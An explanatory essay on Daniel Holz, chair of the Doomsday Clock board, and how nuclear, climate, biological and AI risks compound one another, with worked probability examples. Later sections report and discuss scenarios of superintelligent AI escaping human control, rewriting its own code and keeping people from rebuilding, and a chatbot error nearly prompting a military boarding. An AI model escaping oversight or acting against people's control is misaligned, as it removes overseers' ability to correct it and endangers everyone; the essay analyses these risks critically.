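# Daniel Holz on Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear War and Other Connected Catastrophic Risks

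## Daniel Holz and the Doomsday Clock

Daniel Holz is a physicist at the University of Chicago who studies black holes and gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime produced when very dense bodies collide. He also chairs the Science and Security Board, the group of experts that sets the Doomsday Clock, and founded the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). Holz argues that nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence (AI) make one another more dangerous, and that anyone who assesses them one at a time will underestimate the danger. The Clock is relevant to this argument because the board must consider all the dangers together each year and agree on a single time.

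Holz still works mainly as a physicist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page lists research on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as it applies to astrophysics and cosmology. Holz belongs to the collaboration behind LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, and was on the team that announced the first detection of gravitational waves in early 2016. In 2017 the collaboration had another first, a collision of two neutron stars that astronomers observed in both light and gravitational waves. None of this work concerns missiles or machine learning, but Holz brings from it a habit of treating an unknown quantity as a range of possible values, which is hard to reconcile with a clock that shows a single time.

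Holz was still an associate professor when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the non-profit publisher behind the Doomsday Clock, announced that Holz would join its board, along with the New Yorker writer Elizabeth Kolbert and the former White House arms-control official Jon Wolfsthal. Holz was co-chair by December 2022 (Spinazze, 2022) and chair by July 2024 (Starkey, 2024). XLab dates from roughly the same years, and Holz also teaches a course at Chicago called "Are We Doomed?"

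Holz uses "existential risk" more loosely than many people do. In Frazier, Holz and Patja's *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (2024), a podcast episode from the legal-affairs site Lawfare, he applies the term to outcomes ranging from perhaps hundreds of millions of deaths and the collapse of society as we know it to human extinction. A nuclear exchange between major powers counts, even if billions of people survive. A stray black hole would be just as destructive, but Holz spends little time on it because the odds are so low. XLab assesses each danger by how catastrophic it would be, how likely it is and what anyone can do about it.

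Holz's probabilities of doom refer to the end of civilization. In early 2026, Holz described this to Shapira (2026), host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, as a world that may still have people but has no electricity, cell phones or functioning governments. Holz said that midnight on the Clock means roughly the same thing. This is a lower bar than extinction, so Holz's numbers will seem stranger than they are to a reader who takes them as probabilities of extinction.

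### How the board sets the time

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin at the University of Chicago in 1945 to tell the public and policymakers what such weapons could do. The Clock first appeared on the Bulletin's cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose that position in part because it "looked good" to her.

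Until his death in 1973, Bulletin editor Eugene Rabinowitch alone decided when to move the Clock's hand. He talked to scientists and policy experts around the world before deciding, and explained each change in the magazine. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over, and the job later passed to the Science and Security Board. That board now has 18 members, with backgrounds ranging from nuclear science and diplomacy to military history, and meets twice a year.

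As Holz describes the procedure, members first split into groups by subject and write white papers on what has happened in their field and what worries them. The subjects are nuclear risk, climate, biology and "disruptive technologies", which include AI, hypersonic missiles and warfare in space. Misinformation also gets a good deal of attention. Each group then presents its findings to the full board. Holz told Shapira that in recent years the biologists' presentation has always been the most frightening.

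The board then asks whether these risks have grown or shrunk over the past year, and how the present compares with the whole history of the Clock. It uses the first answer to decide which direction to move the hand and the second to decide roughly where to set it. Without the historical comparison, a run of slightly bad years could move the hand to midnight while the world was still much safer than in 1953. Members also consult colleagues in their own fields and the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. They argue, with some passion by Holz's account, until they agree on one number, which the Bulletin announces in late January.

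Holz told Shapira that the board sets the time through informed discussion and consensus, and that "there's no math involved". Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that many board members run computer models in their own research, but that the time is a judgment about whether humanity is safer or in more danger than in earlier years.

Holz also insists that the Clock is an assessment of present danger, based on the past year and the longer record, and not a forecast. It carries no date. But the board has sometimes been less careful and made statements about the future. In 2015 its members wrote that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", and in 2016 they repeated the line and added that the probability had not gone down. The board therefore seems to make a rough claim about likelihood but declines to put a figure on it.

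Holz's role is to run the discussion. The annual statement goes out under the board's name, and Holz told Shapira that speaking for the Clock is distinct from speaking personally. The difference matters most for AI, on which Holz has been much more explicit when speaking for himself than the board has been.

### From one danger to several

The Clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons, and its early movements closely followed the arms race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* puts the hand at three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, and at two in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The hand moved back to 12 minutes in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1991, when the Cold War was over and the two countries signed the first START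 treaty to cut their long-range arsenals, the directors set the hand at 17 minutes, the furthest it has ever been from midnight. That setting fell outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn.

The Clock did not move in response to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. It stood at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, when it was moved further from midnight. Treaties, tests and new arsenals change slowly enough for an occasional review to take them into account, but a crisis that begins and ends within two weeks can pass without changing the Clock, even when it brings the world nearer to nuclear war than any other event in the record.

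The Bulletin gradually began to consider other dangers. As early as 1980 it cited "crises of resources" alongside the stalled arms talks. In 2007 the board formally decided that the Clock should also reflect climate change and rapid developments in the life sciences and other emerging technologies, and set it at five minutes to midnight. In 2010 the board moved it back to six minutes, partly because of the Copenhagen climate conference and partly because the United States and Russia were close to a new arms treaty. By 2020 the board had added online information warfare, which it called a threat multiplier, meaning something that makes other dangers more likely or worse, and had begun to give the time in seconds.

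The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock to 90 seconds to midnight in 2023, largely because of the war in Ukraine, then to 89 in 2025 and 85 in January 2026, the closest yet. The overview page of the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* counts 27 resets since 1947. Only eight of them moved the hand away from midnight, most recently in 2010.

Biology and AI make up a large share of the board's reasons for the latest change. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board's statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that "mirror life", laboratory-made cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, might spread without any natural check. It also warned that AI could help someone design pathogens against which people have no effective defence. Its broader concerns about AI were organisations' critical uses of language models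 that still make things up, the spread of AI through the American, Russian and Chinese militaries, and AI's power to amplify disinformation. Nuclear risks still came first in the text, which cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. Holz told Shapira that AI increasingly dominates the disruptive-technology heading.

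The widening makes sense if the Clock is meant to cover every way humans could end civilization, but it undermines comparisons between years. The 1953 setting of two minutes to midnight reflected the danger of nuclear war, while the 2026 setting of 85 seconds also reflects climate change, engineered organisms, AI and damage to the supply of public information. "Closest ever" may well be true, but part of the difference between the two settings could come from counting more dangers rather than from the world becoming more dangerous.

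### What a single number leaves out

Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* placed the Clock somewhere between a meaningless art project and a precise scientific measurement. That seems about right, and most problems arise when people treat the Clock as a precise measurement.

The Doomsday Clock shows a single time, which doesn't convey how uncertain or divided the board is. A board confident that the danger is moderate might well publish the same time as one split between mild worry and despair. When Shapira asked for the chance that civilization ends from any cause over something like a century, Holz gave a distribution instead of a single number. A figure below 20 percent would come as a shock to Holz, and most of the weight lies around 30 or 40 percent, perhaps up to 50. This is Holz's personal estimate and the board has not endorsed it.

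The number also combines dangers that behave quite differently. Nuclear war has a fairly literal midnight, since a full exchange could be over within an hour. Climate change has no such moment, and Bronson conceded in an interview quoted by UChicago News that it is much harder to say what "before" and "after" midnight would mean for the climate, where people may pass a point of no return and not feel the effects until years later. Someone who hears "85 seconds" also can't work out how many of the missing seconds belong to which danger. Shapira made a similar complaint, that a person could read the whole 2026 statement and not learn that the board worries about AI systems pursuing aims of their own.

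*It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, published on Scientific American's blog site when the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight, also objected to the scale. It argued that the first setting had no scientific basis and left later setters plenty of room to move the hand back but very little to move it forward. It asked whether they would have to start moving the hand in seconds, and within a few years they did. The seconds have no fixed meaning either. The Clock stood at 17 minutes in 1991, twelve times the current 85 seconds, but it does not follow that catastrophe is now twelve times likelier, or likelier by any other multiple.

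Holz does not really dispute this. He told Shapira that the board gets one number, with no probability distribution and little room for nuance, "and so our message has to be pretty clear". The defence is that the Clock is meant to get attention. Holz thinks attention offers protection because people knew they were in danger during the Cold War and took care, whereas the same danger leaves far more room for blunders when the world has stopped thinking about it. Robert Rosner, a Chicago physicist and former chair of the board, compares the Clock to a canary in a coal mine, which gave miners a useful warning without measuring the concentration of gas.

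This is a convincing account of what the Clock is for. It does less to justify what the board and its chair say about the Clock, because "the most dangerous moment ever" is a claim about how much danger there is, and an alarming signal is not evidence of the amount. A practical worry is that the Clock has stood at 100 seconds to midnight or closer since 2020, which leaves the board few ways to signal that things have got worse. Kevin Frazier, the host of the Lawfare episode, asked Holz whether the Clock was meant to provoke a little healthy panic and whether moving it back might breed complacency. Holz replied with the Clock's history and the board's procedure. He offered no evidence in either interview on whether the warning changes what governments do.

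### The doomsday equation

Shapira proposed a remedy: the board should first work out a probability, then set the Clock, and publish a table for translating one into the other. Holz loved the idea and was already at work on something close to it, a "doomsday equation" that would put the board's reasoning into mathematical form. (There was a conditional probability on Holz's blackboard during the interview. It turned out to belong to a cosmology problem.)

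The chance that civilization will end is hard to estimate because there are no past cases to count. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there has been only one civilization and it has not ended. The observed frequency is therefore zero, which is very little help in estimating the risk for next year. Holz instead takes a Bayesian approach, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. It starts from a stated estimate, the prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. For the doomsday equation, this means writing down every danger as a separate term, choosing a prior for each, specifying how the terms affect one another, and defending each of those choices before calculating the total.

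Such an equation would still depend on judgment. With so little data, the result would depend heavily on the priors, as Holz concedes, and a total to the nearest percent could look far more exact than the guesses behind it. But other people could see those guesses. At present, an outsider who thinks 85 seconds is wrong has no specific estimate to dispute. With an equation, the same critic could accept the figure for nuclear war, reject the one for engineered pathogens, and calculate how much that changed the total. The board could also give a range for its answer.

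In early 2026 Holz said that work on the equation had only begun, and that he hoped it might one day inform the setting of the Clock. He called even the attempt "a sobering exercise". The numbers sounded reasonable when he treated each danger separately. But once he added interaction terms, which represent how much one danger changes the probability of another, even mild links changed the result radically.

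## How one danger raises the others

Holz's case for assessing the dangers together depends on specific links between them. When Shapira asked for the three most likely causes of humanity's end, Holz declined to separate them. He found nuclear war the easiest to picture, since it could happen in the next hour, but he could think of many ways something else could start it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) takes a similar view of AI. The federation, a think tank, held workshops on AI and biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risk and the armed forces. The more than 300 participants kept returning to the idea that the risk from AI comes from how powerful tools interact with the institutions that use them. According to *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), the federation's summary of the 18-month project, AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction"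 of existing dangers. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, and it is not fully independent of Holz's board, because board member Jon Wolfsthal helped lead the project.

### From climate damage to war

The longest chain begins with climate change. Holz expects warming to ruin farmland and water supplies, which could drive tens or even hundreds of millions of people from their homes. States might then fight over clean water and usable land, and some of those fights could draw in countries with nuclear weapons. A nuclear war that began this way might never have started without the warming.

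The evidence is good for the first step but thin for the later ones. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that floods in the Congo River Basin displaced 350,000 people and that record rainfall in southeast Brazil displaced more than half a million. Those numbers are far below tens of millions, and the board did not connect either disaster to any fighting. It also did not blame the climate for any of the three conflicts of 2025 that involved nuclear powers (Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran). Those conflicts can't refute Holz's argument, which is about the coming decades. The later steps are plausible, but neither Holz nor the board has offered a case to support them.

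### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and machines through which leaders order or hold back a nuclear launch. In *Is AI Pushing Us Closer to Nuclear Disaster?* (2025), an episode of the investigative outlet Reveal's podcast More To The Story, Holz said that the likely arrival of AI in these systems "makes me most nervous". Officials usually answer that a human will stay in the loop, meaning a person must approve any launch. Holz replied that this person would be "100% informed by AI". The person would also be in a hurry, since by Holz's figures a US president has between seven and nine minutes to decide after an alert.

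Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders share this worry. At a Vatican meeting described in *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), they warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over existential decisions.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that the best-known fear, that AI itself will launch nuclear weapons, is misplaced. There are no past nuclear wars for a system to learn from, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. A US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Above all, the commentary argues, political leaders don't give away the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to. It cites a review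 of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also discusses a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but by its argument no government will let a model make that decision.

Scharre and Depp (2026) also find in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other military operations and office work.

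All this is a strong reason to doubt one scenario that Holz put to Shapira, in which an AI system with complete control of the weapons hallucinates something and ends civilization. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about a person who relies on AI for information, because a president can refuse advice from any machine and still depend on a picture of events that machines assembled.

AI Frontiers agrees that AI is making nuclear war more likely, because it fuels an arms race, encourages miscalculation and leaves leaders less time to decide. The commentary gives the example of hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them. It estimates that they cut the time for verifying an attack and choosing a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. It disagrees with Holz mostly about who would start the war.

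An AI error has also nearly led to a military confrontation. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays an account from CNN's sources of an episode during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

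The operation was a boarding, not a missile launch, and people caught the mistake, which supports keeping people in the loop. But they caught it by going back to the original intelligence, and a president with seven minutes to decide may not be able to do that. The report's familiar format apparently contributed to the error. The Federation of American Scientists lists automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, as a main risk even if AI proves to be a fairly normal and manageable technology.

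Accurate information would not remove the problem either. In the Bulletin article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants compared continuing a ground war with Iran that the United States could win with launching a nuclear strike on a major city, which would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Of those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

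The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent. Most of that support was for the smaller strike, which looked moderate by comparison.

The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were not presidents or generals, so it cannot show whether AI has made a launch more likely. But it suggests that software could change a leader's decision just by selecting and arranging the options, without presenting any false information.

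### Disinformation, pathogens and mirror life

Disinformation can add to the danger without directly causing a catastrophe. The board warned that AI could amplify false and misleading information, undermining the public discussion that societies need to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Disinformation would therefore raise several terms at once in an equation like the one Holz is attempting. The board treats the decline of international cooperation in much the same way, as a cause that all the dangers share.

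According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders, whose countries both have nuclear weapons, have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. It is much harder to find out how much such fakes have weakened any government's response, and neither the commentary nor the board's statement gives an estimate.

The board's warning about engineered pathogens concerns AI tools that also have good uses. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. The board separately warned that the United States is losing public health staff and infrastructure, so the country would be less able to respond to an engineered outbreak.

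In cases like this, the federation's report defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the people who might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. AI may increase all three. In a hypothetical case where it raised each by a fifth, the risk would go up by about 73 percent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). The evidence for this link is still mostly about what AI could do, and the board cited no outbreak that began with an AI design.

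Holz uses mirror life as an example of a discovery that turned dangerous as scientists thought it through. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and life on Earth uses only one version. Making a cell with the opposite handedness seemed interesting and even useful, since a mirror-image drug might pass through the stomach intact. Then biologists realised that nothing in nature had evolved to eat or compete with such a cell, so one that could reproduce might kill people, animals and plants everywhere. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries urged that nobody create one.

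Holz counts AI among the technologies that have great benefits and a chance of causing catastrophe. Mirror life could be catastrophic even without war or AI, so it isn't much of a link between dangers. It is more useful as an example of what a doomsday equation can miss. Holz had not heard of it a few years ago, so an equation written then would probably have left it out.

### What mild links do to the total

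Holz has said that even "very mild couplings" between the dangers radically change the result, but he did not tell Shapira how strong those couplings were. An example with invented numbers, not Holz's, shows how this could happen.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war over some period is 10 percent if nothing else goes wrong. Three stressors, such as mass displacement, faulty AI in warning systems and widespread disinformation, might raise that risk. Each has a 50 percent chance of occurring, independently of the others, and multiplies the risk of war by 1.5 if it does.

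| Stressors that occur | Chance of this | Risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 10% |
| One | 37.5% | 15% |
| Two | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Three | 12.5% | 33.8% |

Weighting each possible risk by its probability gives an expected risk of 19.5 percent. The same result follows from averaging each stressor's effect first. A stressor that is equally likely to multiply the risk by 1 or by 1.5 multiplies it by 1.25 on average, so three of them multiply it by 1.25³, or about 1.95. A forecaster who ignored the stressors would report 10 percent, just over half the expected risk.

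So Holz's remark can be right, but much depends on what counts as mild. If each stressor multiplied the risk by 1.1 instead, the total would be only 11.6 percent, and it would take about 14 such stressors to double the original figure. Plain multiplication also fails when enough stressors combine. Six stressors at 1.5, all occurring together, would put the risk of war at 114 percent, so a serious equation needs to level off before it reaches 100 percent.

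The same example shows why blame is hard to divide among the stressors. Removing any one of the three lowers the risk from 19.5 to 15.6 percent, or by 3.9 points. Three such reductions add up to 11.7 points, but the stressors together added only 9.5. The sum is too large because some of the extra risk arises only when stressors coincide, and that risk is counted once for each stressor involved. If a government removed all three in turn, the risk would fall by 3.9 points, then 3.1, then 2.5, so whichever stressor it removed first would look the worst. Averaging over every possible order would assign each stressor 3.2 points, but this is a convention for dividing the total and doesn't establish how much risk each one caused.

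Holz asked Shapira whether a war would be "because of nuclear weapons or because of AI" if an AI system in command and control hallucinated and launched the missiles. Shapira was happy to attribute it to both. That seems right, since removing either one would have prevented the war. Holz doubted that the distinction was worth much time. It mostly isn't for a government deciding where to spend money, which needs to know how much the risk would fall if it dealt with a particular danger. That question has an answer even when the blame can't be divided, though the answer depends on what else the government has already fixed.

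### When links add no danger

A link between two dangers raises the total risk only if it makes at least one of them more likely, as it would if displacement made a war more likely. If two catastrophes each have a 10 percent chance of happening and are independent, the chance of at least one is 19 percent (1 minus 0.9 × 0.9). If they always happen together, that chance is only 10 percent. The pathways Holz describes do raise the separate probabilities, but calling dangers "interconnected" is not enough to show that one makes another more likely.

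Double counting is another risk. An expert who estimates the chance of nuclear war is presumably thinking of the actual world, which already includes climate change, disinformation and military AI. In the invented example, that expert might well say 19.5 percent. Someone who mistook this for the risk without stressors and multiplied it by 1.95 again would get 38 percent. Holz's equation therefore needs starting estimates that leave out the other dangers, and these are hard to get because nobody has observed a world without them. Estimates from the Cold War would at least leave out modern AI.

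Some links may also reduce danger. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missile launches, and Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided that people understand its risks better. In the invented example, if AI in warning systems multiplied the risk of war by 0.8 instead of 1.5, the total would fall from 19.5 to 14.1 percent, which is lower than with no AI. Holz also sees a protective link in the Cold War, when he thinks fear of the bomb made people more careful.

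### The dispute over climate change

Shapira agrees with Holz about most of the dangers but not about climate change. Shapira put the chance that climate change directly kills half of humanity by 2050 at about 1 percent, and later allowed 2 percent for a climate disaster on the scale of the other risks. The estimate for nuclear war was about 20 percent. Shapira added that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, never predicts a high chance of extinction in its reports, and that there was no need to be gloomier than the panel.

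Holz argues that in a world with climate change, "all these other risks go up significantly" compared with a world without it. Holz concedes that climate change is likely to cause fewer direct deaths than nuclear war in the coming decades. Climate change "in and of itself", with everything else held fixed, is also not on the level of a full nuclear war, but Holz does not think everything else will stay fixed.

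The two positions are closer than they sound, because Shapira's 1 or 2 percent leaves out the wars that climate change might help to start. If climate change makes nuclear war only a tenth more likely than it would otherwise be, Shapira's 20 percent would be about 18 percent without it. That difference is as large as Shapira's whole estimate for direct deaths. This comparison depends on whether a tenth is a fair guess. Holz offered no figure, and one can't be derived from the displacement that the board reports.

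They also disagreed about whether people could fix the problem later. Shapira thinks that putting sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere to cool the planet could give people another fifty years, by which time better technology will exist. Holz considers this worth studying but doubts that it would work on the necessary scale, and it would not stop acidification. Holz also asked why innovation would rescue us from climate change but not from AI. Shapira answered that people may get only one attempt at controlling a very powerful AI system. Holz thinks the climate is not so different, because it takes decades to respond to anything people do, and by the time the damage becomes intolerable it will be too late for a quick repair.

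## How Holz compares AI with nuclear war

Holz's view of AI has changed a good deal since early 2024, while his view of nuclear war has barely changed. In February 2024 he spoke at a campus event with Rachel Bronson, who still ran the Bulletin. According to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, Bronson said that the board was "not yet convinced" that AI was an existential threat. Holz agreed, because there was so much uncertainty about how dangerous AI was. Yet he counted misinformation and disinformation as existential threats, since they make it hard to know what is real. The distinction was odd, because disinformation qualified by making other dangers harder to deal with, and AI could have qualified for the same reason.

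In December 2024 Holz told Frazier and colleagues that nuclear risk was "underappreciated" but AI risk was not. He said people were discussing AI at all levels and regulation looked possible, while almost every sign about nuclear risk was discouraging. He was mainly comparing how much attention the two risks received. He would not say that AI could wait, but he called nuclear risk "incredibly urgent and perhaps even more relevant".

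By July 2025, the show notes for *Existential Risk* (2025), a podcast episode with Holz, listed among other threats AI deciding that humans are too irrational and inefficient to keep around, though that wording may be the show's own. In early 2026 Holz told Shapira that nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI were all major problems, but that AI had "a slightly different character" and nuclear risk was "much more present and in our faces right now".

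凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Holz's latest statement from American coverage on 25 September 2026, in which he called AI an "extremely urgent threat". The phrase was translated from English into Chinese and back, so "extremely" may not be his exact word. Asked about researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10 percent, Holz did not endorse the number but welcomed that people could finally discuss such risks worldwide.

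The question probably referred to a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that the researcher gave that estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), computer scientists at the University of Chicago and Northwestern called fears of an imminent threat largely exaggerated but still advised caution.

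Holz now speaks about AI with an urgency he once reserved mostly for nuclear war. But he has not withdrawn anything he said about nuclear war, and his urgency about AI doesn't mean he considers it the greater danger.

### Why nuclear war comes first

Holz begins his case with the speed of nuclear war. Certain individuals can each order a launch without checks and balances, and nobody can do anything about the missiles once they are in the air. The Daily Climate's *We’re 89 seconds from midnight*, a summary of a 2025 interview with Holz, adds that the weapons remain on hair-trigger alert.

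Holz also thinks the world was lucky to survive the Cold War, and that if history could be run many times, civilization would not get through it in many of the runs. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, the American and Soviet leaders during the Cuban Missile Crisis, did not want to end civilization over Cuba, but they came close because of mistakes, poor communication and weapons they did not fully control. Holz thinks *The Doomsday Machine*, by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, should be mandatory reading on this. In Shapira's summary of the book, Khrushchev backed down partly because he feared losing control of the weapons in Cuba. The Americans didn't know this and concluded that standing firm had worked.

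New START expired about a week before Holz spoke to Shapira. Holz called its expiry one of the most consequential recent events and was dismayed that most people had not noticed. Arms control helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from more than 70,000 to about 13,000, of which perhaps 5,000 are ready to use, and Holz fears that the total will now rise again. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), before New START expired, the board urged the United States and Russia to keep to the treaty's central limits, exchange data and start negotiating at once.

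Holz says fewer weapons make nuclear war less likely, but the number of weapons isn't the only factor. The Cuban missile crisis happened in 1962, when arsenals were less than half the size of their later peak. The greater loss may be what Holz calls the "mechanism of trust and control", the habits of talking and checking that the two sides built up around their treaties.

The new arms race also involves three countries: the United States, Russia and China. Holz compares it to the three-body problem in physics, in which three objects pulling on one another usually follow unstable paths, and says that three nations cannot reach parity. If each country wants more weapons than the other two combined, the arsenals grow without limit. The United States and Russia could each have at least as many weapons as the other two countries combined only if China had none.

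This only applies to countries that insist on matching the combined total of their rivals. A country that just wants enough surviving missiles to retaliate can stop building much earlier, so the instability comes from what governments want rather than from there being three of them. The board has been inconsistent about how far the race has gone. In its main statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said competition had become "a full-blown arms race", but in the longer nuclear section it saw only signs of one.

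### The cloud around AI

Holz told Shapira that there is a "cloud of uncertainty" around AI. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where the probabilities are large, the consequences are clear, and history allows people to "start to make real estimates". He doesn't know whether the worst dangers from AI are a few years or several decades away, or what an uncontrollable system would do. As an example of forecasters' poor record on AI, Holz told Frazier that a poll taken a few years before ChatGPT would probably have put its abilities decades in the future.

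The contrast is fair but easy to overstate. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so the historical evidence is limited to near misses, and people still have to judge how near those were. They know much better what the weapons would do.

Uncertainty is also a poor reason for setting a danger aside, because if nobody knows how dangerous something is, the range of reasonable estimates should be wide and include some alarming numbers. In February 2024 Holz cited uncertainty as a reason not to call AI a current existential threat. Two years later Holz was just as uncertain about the details, but gave Shapira a substantial probability and was "totally open" to a much higher one. Shapira noted that the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of doom below 0.1 percent.

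### Do the numbers fit together?

Holz gave Shapira three estimates that bear on the comparison.

| Outcome | Period | Holz's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of civilization from any cause | About a century | Peak at 30–40%, perhaps up to 50%; below 20% would be a shock |
| Uncontrollable superintelligent AI | By 2050 | 10–20%, possibly much higher |
| Getting through the Cold War | About 45 years | 50% at best |

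Shapira put the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2050 at about 50 percent. Holz gave his 10 to 20 percent in reply, so it is also an estimate of loss of control. He was "more fuzzy" on what would happen next and declined to add "and then we're all doomed". A few minutes later Shapira restated the figure as the chance of AI killing everybody, which is a different estimate, and Holz did not object. Someone who accepted Holz's figure and thought that half of such cases would end in extinction should put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent.

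The Cold War estimate is harder to reconcile with the total. If the chance of getting through 45 years was 50 percent and the risk was the same every year, then the yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)⁴⁵ = 0.5, so *r* is about 1.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of disaster from nuclear war alone over a century is 79 percent, about twice the peak of Holz's estimate for all dangers combined.

Shapira suggested a lower risk of about 1 percent a year, which Holz found "very optimistic". Even at that rate, the risk over a century would be 63 percent.

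| Constant yearly risk | By 2050 (24 years) | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 39% |
| 1% | 21% | 63% |
| 1.5% (Cold War odds) | 31% | 79% |

One way to close the gap is to suppose that most nuclear wars would not end civilization. If only one in three did, the risk over a century would drop to about 40 percent. That would still account for the entire total, with nothing left for AI or engineered pathogens, and Holz usually talks as though a nuclear launch would end civilization.

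Another way to reach 40 percent is to suppose thirty-three years of risk at the Cold War rate, followed by lasting safety. Holz does say "I have hope". But he could not consistently argue that the risk is already lower than it was in the Cold War, because he has called this the most dangerous moment in the history of the Clock.

Holz's Bayesian approach offers a third possibility, because surviving the Cold War is evidence about how dangerous it was. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in 1945 the world was equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 90 percent chance of surviving the next 45 years, or very dangerous, with a 10 percent chance. The overall chance of survival was then 50 percent. Having survived, people should now be 90 percent confident that they live in the safer world, and if the yearly risks stay the same, the chance of disaster over the next century is about 29 percent.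 But Holz takes the near misses as evidence of a dangerous world that got lucky, which raises the estimate.

Holz did not choose among these assumptions, and he didn't need to for a guess made in conversation. Anyone using the doomsday equation would have to choose, though, and the choice could double the result.

The figures for the period to 2050 at least match Holz's ranking. Cold War odds give a 31 percent chance of nuclear catastrophe, compared with 10 to 20 percent for loss of control of AI. But if the AI figure should be "much higher", the order could easily reverse.

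### Is AI in a class of its own?

Shapira puts AI in "a league of its own" because nobody would get a second try, a point that also came up in the argument over climate change. Nuclear war is unlikely in any given year, so people can hope to get through a few more decades without one. Better medicine may keep up with engineered diseases. If a superintelligent AI escaped control, people would have no comparable chance of avoiding disaster.

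Shapira compares this to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in the 1980s. Its designer, Robert Morris, made a mistake in the part meant to limit its spread, and he could no longer control it. Shapira expects a company or a lone researcher to make the same kind of mistake with a far more capable system, perhaps by forgetting to give it an off switch. Such a system might also rewrite its own code, and Shapira says nobody has a good way to ensure that the new version keeps the original aims.

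Holz agreed "completely" that all this was a concern, and thought it was hard to argue that it wouldn't happen while companies and countries are racing. But he sharply disagreed that people could count on muddling through with nuclear weapons.

I don't think irreversibility is enough to separate the two dangers, since nobody can call back a missile either.

 

A better argument is that after a nuclear war, the weapons that destroyed the cities are used up and any survivors can start to rebuild, whereas an AI that had escaped control might still be there to stop them.

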